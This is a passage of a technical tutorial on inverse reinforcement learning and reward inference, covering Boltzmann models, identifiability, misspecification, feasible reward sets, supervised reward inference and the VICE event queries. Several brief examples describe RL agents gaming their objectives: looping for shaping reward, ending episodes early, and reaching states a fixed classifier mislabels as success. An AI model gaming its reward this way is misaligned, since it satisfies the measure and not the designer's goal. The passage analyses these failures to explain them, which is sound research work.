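The expert's choices determine only the product of $\beta$ and the difference in value between the options. If the expert picks the left slot three times as often as the right, a learner that assumes $\beta=1$ infers that the left slot is worth 1.10 more, and one that assumes $\beta=2$ infers 0.55. Both rank the left slot higher, so assuming the wrong $\beta$ does no harm until someone combines the learned reward with a number on a fixed scale. Suppose the designer subtracts a hand-written penalty of 0.8 for using the left slot, which is next to a lamp. The left slot then still leads by 0.30 if the learner assumed $\beta=1$, but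 trails by 0.25 if it assumed $\beta=2$.

A wrong discount factor can reverse the preference without any such penalty. Suppose filling the near slot earns a reward of 1 immediately and filling the far slot earns 2 after ten more steps. An operator with a discount factor of 0.9 values the far slot at $2\times0.9^{10}\approx0.70$, so with $\beta=1$ the operator chooses the near slot 57.5% of the time. A learner that has the right $\beta$ and the right reward for the near slot, but assumes a discount factor of 0.99, correctly infers the operator's discounted value of 0.70 for the far slot. It then divides by $0.99^{10}\approx0.90$ and estimates the far slot's reward as 0.77 instead of 2. An agent that plans with this estimate and a discount factor of 0.99 goes to the near slot. With the true reward, it would value the far slot at 1.81 and go there instead.

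### Can behaviour separate reward from irrationality?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner cannot infer both the expert's reward and the expert's errors from recordings without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, a function that takes any reward and returns a policy, and that contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner has to find a pair that produces the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows that policy and the environment perfectly, so more recordings could not help.

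Any reward at all can be part of such a pair, because some planner ignores its input and always returns the observed policy. For a person who always puts the book on the shelf, these three explanations fit perfectly:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces book-shelving whatever the reward is.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action they actually take and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
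- The person gets −1 for each action they actually take and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the *lowest* immediate reward.

They predict exactly the same behaviour as the sensible explanation that the person likes tidy shelves and is sometimes clumsy. An agent that acts on this evidence could do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy the agent chooses, some reward makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

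When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to the program for any fitting pair produces the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few short instructions are enough to build each of the three odd pairs from the policy, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. A sensible pair should need a longer program, because its program also has to specify which actions were mistakes.

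A preference for short programs also hardly distinguishes a person who loves tidy shelves from one who hates them but always acts to produce them. We can turn the first description into the second by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back, which adds a few symbols to the program and leaves the behaviour unchanged. Observing the expert in more environments can reduce ambiguity from reward shaping, but it need not reduce this ambiguity, because the reversed planner and reward predict the same behaviour in every environment.

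The argument has a technical gap because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that expresses the sensible pair in one symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state their results for "reasonable" languages, a term without an agreed definition. The gap weakens the proof more than the conclusion, since a language designed to favor the sensible pair already contains the missing assumption.

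### Assumptions and data that settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are claims about the reward or the planner that observing behaviour cannot establish. People evidently share such assumptions, since they often agree on when someone is being irrational. Even a modest assumption can help a lot. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a driving study that estimated a person's expertise by assuming that hitting obstacles is undesirable. This assumption rules out the possibility that a driver who hits obstacles is highly skilled and wants to crash.

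Standard IRL has always made an assumption of this kind. The Boltzmann model with a positive $\beta$ makes better actions more likely, which rules out the person who hates tidy shelves but always shelves the book. The assumption must also describe the size and pattern of the expert's errors accurately, which is difficult in practice.

Other kinds of data can supplement good demonstrations. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) presents LEOPARD, a method that trains one reward on good demonstrations, failed demonstrations and a person's comparisons between two pieces of behaviour. It treats a good demonstration as preferred to the agent's current behaviour, and that behaviour as preferred to a failed demonstration. Each type and source of feedback can have its own $\beta$. When demonstrations and comparisons were limited, LEOPARD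 outperformed the usual approach of learning from the demonstrations first and then adjusting to the comparisons.

Brown and his co-authors generated this feedback by computer from the true reward, using a similar probability formula for the comparisons, so they did not test how well LEOPARD works when people answer in some other way. Answering a question is also behaviour, and the learner has to assume that the answers are sincere, though this is easier to accept than the assumption that a person steers a robot arm near-optimally.

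### Which wrong models still give the right reward

If some behavioural model is unavoidable and every model is somewhat wrong, the designer needs to know which errors matter. Skalse and Abate consider a learner that assumes one model while the expert follows another. The assumed model *tolerates* the error if, given unlimited data, the learner always learns a reward that ranks policies in the same order as the true reward. They also study a weaker requirement, that the learned and true rewards have the same optimal policies.

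They prove that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when three kinds of change can turn one into the other: potential-based shaping with the environment's discount factor, multiplication by a positive constant, and moving reward between an action's possible next states so that its average stays the same. Suppose a model of the expert can recover the right order when it is correct. It then tolerates an error exactly when the real expert behaves as the assumed one would with a reward changed in these ways. For example, an expert with $\beta=2$ behaves like one with $\beta=1$ and doubled rewards. Doubling preserves the order, so the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong $\beta$, as long as $\beta$ is the same for every choice.

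As Schwarzer and colleagues summarise the result, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds the right optimal policies if the expert takes optimal actions most often, whatever the pattern of the remaining errors. It fails if the expert has a persistent bad habit, such as a driver who takes the wrong exit on most days.

Errors in the discount factor matter much more. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), no model that leaves shaping undetermined is robust to even the smallest error in it. The corridor with positions A, B and C, where reaching C gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, shows why. Adding a shaping term with a potential of −100 at B and 0 elsewhere, computed with the expert's discount factor of 0.9, gives a reward of −90 for stepping from A to B and 100 for stepping back. The expert discounts the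 100 to 90, so the round trip adds up to zero and the expert still walks to C.

An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values the step back at 99, so each round trip earns it 9. Walking back and forth forever is worth about 450 to it, far more than finishing at C. The expert's recordings are the same with and without the shaping term, so a learner that assumes 0.99 must return the same answer in both cases, and it will be badly wrong in one of them. With a larger potential, a smaller error in the discount factor causes the same failure.

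Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then measured how far the inferred reward can be from the true one, and found that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the reward. These results cover every possible reward, including strange ones like the corridor with a −100 potential, so they do not show how often the inference will go wrong on real tasks.

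*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. But if the human policy is log-concave (the logarithm of its probabilities is a concave function), the reward error is at most proportional to the model error. In experiments with several simulated biases, and in an analysis of real human behaviour, the reward error fell consistently as the human model became more accurate. Better models of people are therefore worth having, although a designer who cannot check for log-concavity has no guarantee for a particular task.

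### Returning every reward that fits

Instead of choosing one reward, a learner can return the *feasible set*, which contains every reward consistent with the data. The region that Ng and Russell described in 2000 is the feasible set for an optimal expert. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend the idea to several imperfect demonstrators. Each demonstrator $k$ comes with a number $\epsilon_k$, an upper bound on how far their return falls short of the best possible. If $d_k$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, a reward $r$ stays in the set only if

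$$\max_{d}\; r\cdot d\;-\;r\cdot d_k\;\le\;\epsilon_k$$

where the maximum runs over the occupancy measures of all policies. This needs no formula for the demonstrator's errors. The learner keeps the rewards that satisfy the constraints of all the demonstrators.

Suppose Anna chooses once between a left slot with reward $r$ and a right slot with reward $1-r$. Kim and colleagues also make the rewards sum to 1 to fix their scale. Anna chooses left 80% of the time, and her shortfall is at most 0.1. If $r$ were below 0.44, the right slot would be so much better that choosing left this often would push her shortfall above 0.1. If $r$ were above 0.75, choosing right 20% of the time would do the same. Ben chooses left 95% of the time with a shortfall of at most 0.02, which limits $r$ to between 0.49 and 0.70. This range lies inside Anna's, so any $r$ in it is consistent with both people's choices.

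Every such set, like Ng and Russell's region, includes a reward that makes all choices equally good, here $r=0.5$. Kim and colleagues therefore select the reward under which the demonstrators beat a clearly worse policy by the widest margin. If the worse policy picks slots at random, the selected reward is $r=0.70$.

Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of possible rewards but cannot enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and the bounds are tight, this set comes close to the one an optimal expert would give. It can also come close when no demonstrator is near optimal, as long as every seriously wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's constraint.

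They tested this in a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, different from the others'. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy's return falls short of the best return under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps. Lower values are better.

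| What the demonstrators know | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal each time | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One different portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One different portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum-entropy IRL hardly improves in the second test because it gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, and most of them walk past most of the portals. One weakness of the measure is that a constant reward would score a perfect 0.

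An experiment with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, avoids this problem. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made dummy calls for the rest. Kim and colleagues measured how often the learned reward model scored a correct answer above one with a slight error. Their method averaged 0.70 and maximum entropy averaged 0.32, compared with 0.5 for a constant reward.

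The guarantees depend on the bounds. The constraint can exclude the true reward if $\epsilon_k$ is too small, and it excludes almost nothing if $\epsilon_k$ is too large. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice and suggest starting with loose values and tightening them while watching performance. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, each bound is a normative assumption, because choosing it means assuming that the demonstrator was trying to maximize the true reward and came reasonably close.

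### Choosing the centre of the set

All the rewards in a feasible set explain the demonstrations, but they can lead to different behaviour in a new environment. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) sort existing methods by how they deal with this. Many use an arbitrary reward from the set, which may not be the right one. Others optimize for the worst-case reward in the set, which can make the agent too cautious and the computation hard. Lazzati and Metelli prefer the policy that does best on average over the set. Since a policy's return is linear in the reward, this is the best policy for the average reward, or *centroid*.

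The average depends on the weight given to each reward. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 still makes some expert policies more likely than others before anybody has seen a demonstration. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the values and advantages that a reward can produce, which gives all the relevant policies equal weight.

The centroid then has a simple formula. For an optimal expert who always takes the same action in a given state, it is 1 for that action and 0 for the others, in every state the expert visits. One of Armstrong and Mindermann's odd explanations uses the same reward. For a maximum-causal-entropy expert, the centroid is the logarithm of the expert's probability for each action. AIRL's unrestricted reward also ends up as this logarithm in a problem with a single choice.

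These rewards depend on actions, and Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the effect. They used the centroid to plan in a 10 by 10 grid where the arrow actions were reversed, so that pressing right moved the agent left. The resulting policy repeated the expert's actions as far as possible, much like a policy built directly to mimic the expert. The centroid is a reasonable default when nothing else is known. If the behavioural model is right, the centroid's optimal policy in the original environment is also optimal for the expert's true reward. But averaging, unlike AIRL's restriction to state-only rewards, does not separate the expert's goal from the expert's habits.

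### Learning how people show what they want

Schwarzer and colleagues replace the behavioural model with training data. Their method, Supervised Reward Inference (SRI), needs a collection of tasks with known rewards. Each task has recordings of people or programs indicating the goal, and a separate sample of states labelled with their rewards. A neural network learns to predict a state's reward from the recordings and the state, by minimising the squared error. For a new task, the network uses recordings but no reward labels to predict the reward of any state the agent reaches.

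The recordings need not show good attempts. Schwarzer and colleagues programmed several kinds of demonstrator for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point, or pick up an object and place it somewhere:

- *Noisy* demonstrators reach towards the goal but take a random action with a set probability, as high as 87% in one test.
- *Displaced* demonstrators reach steadily towards a wrong position, in the extreme case the mirror image of the goal.
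- *Hard* demonstrators circle around a wrong position.
- *Gesturing* demonstrators, in the pick-and-place task, only reach towards the goal and never touch the object.

The score is 1 if the arm or object ends at the goal and 0 if it ends no closer than it started. With gestures alone, SRI scored 0.82 on pick-and-place, compared with 0.90 for training on the true reward. Behaviour cloning, GAIL and AIRL scored 0 or below, as one would expect of methods designed to reproduce a gesture. With the hard demonstrators, SRI scored 0.93 on reaching and 0.78 on pick-and-place, compared with 0.96 and 0.90 for the true reward.

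SRI handled systematic errors better than noise. If a demonstrator always points to the mirror image of the goal, the network can learn to undo the reversal, whereas random actions destroy information. The mirrored demonstrator resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's person who does the opposite of what they want. It is impossible to identify such a person from behaviour alone, but it is possible here because the rewards in the training tasks are known.

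This approach needs a lot of labelled data. The main results used 1,280 tasks, with 100 recordings and 10,000 labelled states for each. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task, the score with hard demonstrators fell to 0.50 on reaching and 0.02 on pick-and-place. When the labelled states did not cover the places the agent later explored, the predicted reward sometimes had false peaks that the agent could exploit.

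Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, SRI does as well as the recordings allow. The theorem requires new recordings to come from the same distribution as the training recordings, so a new person must indicate goals in the same ways as the earlier ones. The robot demonstrators were all short programs, and a simulator supplied their rewards. A company building a household robot could give volunteers known goals and record how they point. This would not work if nobody could write down a goal's true reward, because nobody could then label the training states.

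### Assuming a class of rewards or a class of demonstrators

Language models also learn from demonstrations. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model on questions paired with good example answers, usually by making those answers as probable as possible. A question may have millions of correct answers, but the model needs to give only one.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two assumptions that could justify learning from such examples. The *demonstrator-class* assumption is that the expert's way of choosing answers is one of a limited number of candidates. The *reward-class* assumption restricts only the rule for what counts as correct to a limited number of candidates, and lets the expert choose among correct answers in any way. For mathematics, the reward-class assumption means modelling what makes a proof correct, but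 not how particular students write proofs.

When the expert is always correct, restricting the reward to a given class is a weaker assumption than restricting the demonstrator to one. Any list of candidate demonstrators gives a list of at most as many rewards, if each reward accepts exactly the answers that one demonstrator might give. But a short list of rewards can allow far more demonstrators. If each of 100 questions has two correct answers, a single reward allows $2^{100}$ experts who always answer a given question the same way, and infinitely many whose answers vary.

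Maximising the probability of the examples works well under the demonstrator-class assumption, where the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Under the reward-class assumption, it can fail however many examples there are. Suppose one candidate reward accepts 10 answers to a question, another accepts 11, and the only answer on both lists is the one the expert always gives. If the learner models the expert as choosing evenly among correct answers, the observed answer has a probability of 1/10 under the shorter list and 1/11 under the longer one, so the learner always picks the shorter list. If the longer list is the true one, nine of the ten answers the learner accepts are wrong.

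Joshi and colleagues give a learner that avoids this. It starts with equal weight on every candidate reward and answers each question in three steps:

1. Give the answer with the most total weight behind it.
2. Look at the expert's answer, and delete every reward that calls it wrong.
3. Double the weight of every remaining reward that calls the learner's *own* answer wrong.

Nobody tells the learner whether its own answer was correct. The total weight starts at the number of candidate rewards and never rises, because the rewards under which the learner's answer is correct always have at least as much weight as those under which the expert's is. Each time the learner is actually wrong, the weight of the true reward doubles. After $M$ mistakes that weight is $2^M$, which cannot exceed the number of candidates, so with 1,024 candidates the learner makes at most 10 mistakes. A plain majority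 vote among the surviving candidates can make hundreds of mistakes.

For language models, this implies that a model can learn to answer correctly without learning to copy the style of the example answers. It does not show that ordinary fine-tuning fails, because the counterexamples use tiny classes chosen to be difficult, and a real model has knowledge from earlier training that helps it with new questions. The new learner is also not a practical replacement, since it stores a weight for every candidate. If the candidates are all the settings of a reward network with a million 32-bit parameters, it would have to store up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ weights.

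The guarantee also extends to experts who make mistakes, but then the goal is only to do about as well as the expert, and the learner may need many more examples. Chakraborty and Ma (2026) prove in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* that, in the worst case, a model that returns a single answer needs a number of examples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of an arbitrary expert's performance. If the model may return two or more answers and only the best one counts, a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough.

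Suppose an expert gives answer A 52% of the time and answer B 48%, and only the more frequent answer is correct. A model that returns one answer needs thousands of examples to learn which is more frequent, while a model that returns both is certain to include the correct one. A person or a test must then pick the correct one, using information about the reward that the demonstrations did not supply.

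## Stating a goal as an event instead of a reward

VICE starts from the desired outcome, while IRL requires a model of how an expert's goals led to the expert's actions. Fu and colleagues represent the outcome as an event, with $e_t=1$ when it holds at time step $t$, and the agent looks for actions that make the event likely. A designer can set the event's probability by hand, as Fu and colleagues did in their first experiments, or learn it from success examples, as in the second half of the method.

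### Reading a reward as a probability

VICE connects the event to ordinary reinforcement learning by setting

$$r(s_t,a_t)=\log p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)$$

A probability is at most 1, so these rewards are at most 0. This rules out very little, because when attempts have a fixed length, a designer can subtract the largest reward from every reward without changing which behavior is best. The agent doesn't have to observe the event, only estimate its probability. A cleaning robot, for example, never receives a signal that the room is clean and has to judge this from its camera.

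Choosing actions then becomes a problem of inference. Suppose a robot has two buttons, and the event follows the left one with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.2. If the robot presses buttons at random many times and we keep only the attempts in which the event happened, three quarters of those attempts will be left presses, so the inferred policy is to press left 75% of the time. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives the same policy, because the two rewards, $\log 0.6$ and $\log 0.2$, differ by $\log 3$, which makes the left button three times as likely.

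Over many steps, the same reasoning gives the probability of a whole trajectory, given that the event happens at every step:

$$p(\tau\mid e_{1:T}=1)\;\propto\;p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,e^{r(s_t,a_t)}$$

When the dynamics are deterministic, this is the same distribution over trajectories as in maximum-entropy IRL.

### Control as inference before VICE

Treating control as inference is a much older idea. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) traces it to linear control problems with quadratic costs, which are mathematically equivalent to estimating a hidden signal from noisy measurements. Cooper applied probabilistic inference to networks of decisions in 1988. Toussaint and Storkey (2006) handled rewards of 0 or 1 by alternately running inference under a fixed policy and improving that policy. Todorov then showed that, for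 a certain class of problems, solving the Bellman equation is the same computation as passing messages backwards through a chain of random variables.

Kappen and colleagues turned the whole control problem in that class into a single inference problem. One of their examples is a tower of four blocks on a ring with four locations. The task is to rebuild the tower on the opposite side within eight steps, moving one block at a time to a neighbouring location. They gave the model no reward for intermediate states and fixed its first and last states. The inferred first move goes left or right with equal probability, as the symmetry of the ring suggests. Taking the most probable action at each step first spreads the blocks out until each location has one, then stacks them again at the goal. Exact inference soon needs a lot of memory, though. A problem with four blocks, six locations and 11 steps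 took about 15 gigabytes.

The general framework in Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) starts with a reward and turns it into an inference problem by adding a yes-or-no "optimality" variable at each step, whose probability is $e^{r}$. Fu and colleagues instead ask the designer which event should happen, and how often or when, and derive the agent's objective from the answers.

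### The three queries

A query is the condition that the designer places on the event. Fu and colleagues define three:

- ALL: the event happens at every step.
- AT: the event happens at a chosen step $t^*$.
- ANY: the event happens at least once.

Let $p_t$ stand for $p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)$, and let $\beta(s_t,a_t)$ be the probability of satisfying the query from step $t$ onwards after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Before anybody conditions on success, the model treats all actions as equally likely, so $\beta(s_t)$ is the average of $\beta(s_t,a_t)$ over the actions. The agent computes these values backwards from the last step:

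$$\text{ALL:}\quad \beta(s_t,a_t)=p_t\;\mathbb{E}\big[\beta(s_{t+1})\big]$$

$$\text{ANY:}\quad \beta(s_t,a_t)=p_t+(1-p_t)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\beta(s_{t+1})\big]$$

The expectation averages over the possible next states. After the last step, the event has no more chances to happen or fail to happen, so $\beta$ is 1 for ALL and 0 for ANY. The policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to its $\beta$.

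Fu and colleagues write the equations with logarithms. With $Q=\log\beta(s_t,a_t)$ and $V=\log\beta(s_t)$, they become the backup equations that resemble those of reinforcement learning:

$$\text{ALL:}\quad Q(s_t,a_t)=\log p_t+\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\big]$$

$$\text{ANY:}\quad Q(s_t,a_t)=\log\!\Big(p_t+(1-p_t)\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\big]\Big)$$

AT uses the ALL equation but includes $\log p_t$ only at step $t^*$.

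ALL favors consistency because it multiplies the event's probabilities across all steps, so one step where the event is very unlikely ruins the attempt. Under AT, the steps before $t^*$ matter only for getting the agent into position. Under ANY, one step with a high probability of the event is enough, whenever it comes, and a second occurrence adds nothing.

### Two plans over three steps

Suppose a robot must choose between two plans. Under plan 1, the event has a probability of 0.5 at each of three steps. Under plan 2, the probabilities are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. The table gives the probability that each plan satisfies each query, and how often the inferred policy would choose plan 2.

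| Query | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 2 chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALL | 0.125 | 0.00225 | 1.8% |
| AT step 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 64% |
| ANY | 0.875 | 0.910 | 51% |

For ALL, each figure is the product of the three probabilities, and plan 1 scores much higher. For ANY, the backward calculation for plan 2 starts with 0.9 at the last step. One step earlier it gives $0.05+0.95\times0.9=0.905$, and at the start it gives $0.05+0.95\times0.905\approx0.910$. Plan 2 therefore scores higher under ANY, and it also scores higher under AT for step 3.

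The last column shows that the inferred policy does not always choose the better plan. Under ANY, the two plans are almost equally likely to succeed, so the policy chooses between them almost at random. A designer who wants the better plan every time has to give the entropy bonus less weight or pick the most probable action after training.

### How ANY differs from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

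ALL is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with $\log p_t$ as the reward, because the logarithm of a product is a sum with one term per step. An improvement at one step adds the same amount to the total whatever happens at the other steps. Raising the middle probability of plan 2 from 0.05 to 0.5 adds $\log 10 \approx 2.3$.

Under ANY, the value of improving one step depends on the probabilities at the other steps. The same change raises the chance of at least one event from 0.910 to 0.953 when the last step has a probability of 0.9, but from 0.143 to 0.549 when the last step has a probability of 0.05. No fixed reward for the middle step can represent both gains. A designer could recover an ordinary reward by adding to the state a running probability that the event has already happened, but this changes the problem the agent has to solve.

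ANY is closely related to a first-exit problem, in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and the attempt then ends. If the event is certain at the goal and impossible elsewhere, $p_t$ is 1 at the goal, so the future term in the ANY equation disappears, as if the attempt had ended. Elsewhere $p_t$ is 0 and only the future term remains. ANY extends the first-exit problem to goals that the agent cannot recognise with certainty.

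The ANY equation covers only the future, so when the event is uncertain, the policy acts at every step as if the event still had to happen. Fu and colleagues call this the *seeking* policy. They also derive a policy that takes the past into account and becomes indifferent once the event has probably happened. They argue that the two policies behave alike until the event happens, and that the agent's behaviour no longer matters after that. This is reasonable if the attempt ends when the event happens, but if the arm keeps moving, it may pull the book out again.

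The model also treats the events at different steps as independent once the trajectory is known. If a robot holds a book in a position where the event has a probability of 0.1 and waits for 30 steps, the ANY query gives it a 96% chance of success. This is right if each step is a fresh attempt, like another throw of a ball. But if the 0.1 reflects uncertainty about whether this position counts as shelved, the chance stays at 10% however long the robot waits.

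### Random dynamics

When the results of actions are random, conditioning on success favours gambles, as does Ziebart and colleagues' formula for maximum-entropy IRL. Suppose the arm has one move left and must choose between a slow push and a quick flick. The push always leaves the book where the event has a probability of 0.4. Half of all flicks leave it where the probability is 0.9, and the other half leave it where the probability is 0.01. Among the flicks that succeed, 99% landed in the 0.9 position, although only half of all flicks do. The inferred trajectories therefore make good outcomes look more likely than they are.

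In the backup equation, the term $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{V}]$ lets one excellent outcome outweigh terrible outcomes that are likely. The average reward is −2.36 for the flick and −0.92 for the push, yet the inferred policy picks the flick 53% of the time. Levine explains this as an assumption that the agent has some control over the dynamics as well as over its actions.

The variational version takes this control away. Variational inference replaces a distribution that is hard to work with by the closest member of a simpler family. Here the family is

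$$q(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_{t}p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

It uses the true starting states and the true dynamics, so only the policy $\pi$ can vary. The agent minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to the distribution conditioned on the query. This is a measure of how much two distributions differ, and it is zero only when they are the same. The dynamics appear in both distributions and cancel, so apart from a constant the agent maximises

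$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\Big[\log P(\text{query}\mid\tau)-\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

For ALL, the first term is the sum of $\log p_t$, which gives exactly the maximum-entropy objective, and the backup uses the plain average $\mathbb{E}[V]$. The first term is $\log p_{t^*}$ for AT and $\log\big(1-\prod_t(1-p_t)\big)$ for ANY. Because the dynamics cancel, the agent can estimate $J$ from its own attempts without a model of the world. In the example, the policy now picks the flick only 19% of the time.

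With this correction, the agent chooses the push, which succeeds 40% of the time, over the flick, which succeeds 45.5% of the time. A designer who only wants the event to happen as often as possible should prefer the flick. The variational objective favours the push because it averages the logarithm of the probability, which falls steeply as the probability approaches zero. Levine shows that this objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of success, and when the dynamics are random, raising the bound need not raise the probability. The agent's caution is useful if the 0.01 came from a reward that penalises breaking the shelf, but if it is just the probability of success, the agent is more cautious than the designer wanted.

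*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) argues that planning is a separate type of inference, which maximises over policies while averaging over the randomness of the world. With log-probabilities as rewards, one setting of the paper's formula gives the highest probability with which any policy can satisfy the ALL query. Two common substitutes are to find the single most probable trajectory or the best fixed sequence of actions. Both give the same result as planning when the dynamics are deterministic, but a fixed sequence cannot react to unexpected outcomes.

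Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compared these methods on 5,000 small random problems with an all-or-nothing reward at the last step, much like an AT query. Their approximate version of planning inference chose better actions than the other types of inference when the dynamics were very random, but exact versions of the two substitutes did better when the dynamics were nearly deterministic. So the choice of inference matters most for tasks such as throwing, where the same action can have very different results.

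### Tests of the queries

Fu and colleagues compared ANY and ALL on two simulated tasks, with event probabilities set by hand. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner has to reach a target position. The event's probability is $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance to the target, so under ALL the reward at every step is $-d$. In Lobber, a robot arm throws a block towards a goal, and the event again becomes less likely with distance from the goal. They trained every policy for 1,000 iterations and ran five trials. The table gives the distance to the target, with the spread across trials in parentheses.

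| Task and policy | Average distance | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, ANY | 1.35 (0.20) | 0.97 (0.46) |
| HalfCheetah, ALL | 1.33 (0.16) | 2.01 (0.48) |
| HalfCheetah, random actions | 8.95 (5.37) | 5.41 (2.67) |
| Lobber, ANY | 0.61 (0.12) | 0.25 (0.20) |
| Lobber, ALL | 0.59 (0.11) | 0.36 (0.21) |
| Lobber, random actions | 0.93 (0.01) | 0.91 (0.01) |

The average distances are nearly equal, but ANY has the smaller minimum distance, as the equations predict. Fu and colleagues report on their project page that the ANY policy for Lobber tends to throw the block through the goal, while the ALL policy makes a short toss that keeps the block near the goal throughout but reaches it less often.

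The numbers are weaker evidence than the described behaviour. On Lobber, the gap of 0.11 between the minimum distances is about half the spread of either policy, so with five trials it could easily be due to chance. The gap on HalfCheetah is much larger, but the ALL figures are inconsistent. The minimum distance is 2.01 and the average is 1.33, yet a minimum cannot exceed the average over the same attempts. Fu and colleagues do not explain this, and the two columns may come from different attempts or different calculations.

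The HalfCheetah probabilities also work poorly with ANY. At a distance of 1.35, the event has a probability of 0.26 per step, so after 20 steps there, the chance of at least one event is above 99% under this model. The runner then gains almost nothing by going closer, which may be part of why the ANY policy still stayed about one unit away. Stating the goal as an event still required choosing numbers here, since $e^{-d}$ is a hand-written distance reward in another form.

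In *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference*, Rudner, Pong and colleagues (2021) instead define the event as reaching one particular state and compute its probability from a model of the dynamics that the agent learns from its own experience. With a fixed arrival time, the agent gets a reward only at the last step, as with AT. When the arrival time is unknown, the setting resembles ANY, and the agent also estimates how likely it is to arrive at the next step. That estimate sets the weight of the immediate reward relative to the future. The method, ODAC, can also reuse data from earlier policies, while Fu and colleagues' version for an unknown arrival time needs new attempts from the current policy.

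ODAC beat almost every competing method on six simulated tasks, although a hand-written reward learned slightly faster on a simple navigation task. To test the estimate of arrival time, Rudner and colleagues replaced it with a fixed 1% chance of arrival at each step. Averaged over four runs, the final distance to the goal rose from 19% to 53% of the distance at the start of training when a robot pushed an object, and from 13% to 37% when it turned a tap. On the navigation task, it fell from 1.7% to 1.0%. The designer must be able to specify the goal state, such as an object's position, which is difficult when a robot sees only images and may put the book in any open slot.

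### Which query suits which goal

ANY is the natural choice for a goal that the agent has to reach once, such as arriving at a location or hitting a target. It does not penalise the agent for time spent far from the goal or, without discounting, for arriving late. Fu and colleagues introduce discounting as a small chance at each step that the attempt moves to a state where the event can never happen, which gives the agent a reason to reach the goal sooner.

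ALL suits conditions that must hold throughout, such as keeping a unicycle balanced or a car clear of collisions. Because every reward under ALL is zero or negative, an agent can sometimes score higher by ending an attempt early. Suppose a balanced unicycle has an event probability of 0.9 per step. Riding for 100 steps gives a total log-probability reward of about -10.5. Falling over immediately, with an event probability of 0.01 at that step, gives a higher total of about -4.6 if the attempt then ends. To prevent this, the designer can let the attempt run on after a fall and count the remaining steps as failures.

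AT fits goals with a deadline, such as having a robot at a charging station when its shift ends. It also fits the book task better than ANY if the book must be on the shelf at the end, since ANY is also satisfied if the arm inserts the book and then takes it out. However, the agent gets no reward before the deadline, so it may need shaping to learn the task. If the book must also stay in place for a while, the designer can require the event at each of the last ten steps, which is an ALL query over part of the attempt.

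## Learning the event from examples of success

Each query needs the probability of the event at every step. When Fu and colleagues tested the queries, they computed this probability from the distance to a target, which a robot with only a camera cannot measure. The second half of VICE learns the probability from examples of success. It is largely a response to a problem with a simpler method, which trains a classifier on the examples once and uses its output as the reward. A policy can learn to reach states that this classifier wrongly labels as successes.

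### How a policy exploits a fixed classifier

To build a fixed classifier, a person collects images of success and failure and trains a neural network to tell them apart. The network stays the same throughout reinforcement learning. The reward for each image is the logarithm of the network's predicted probability of success. This reward often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal.

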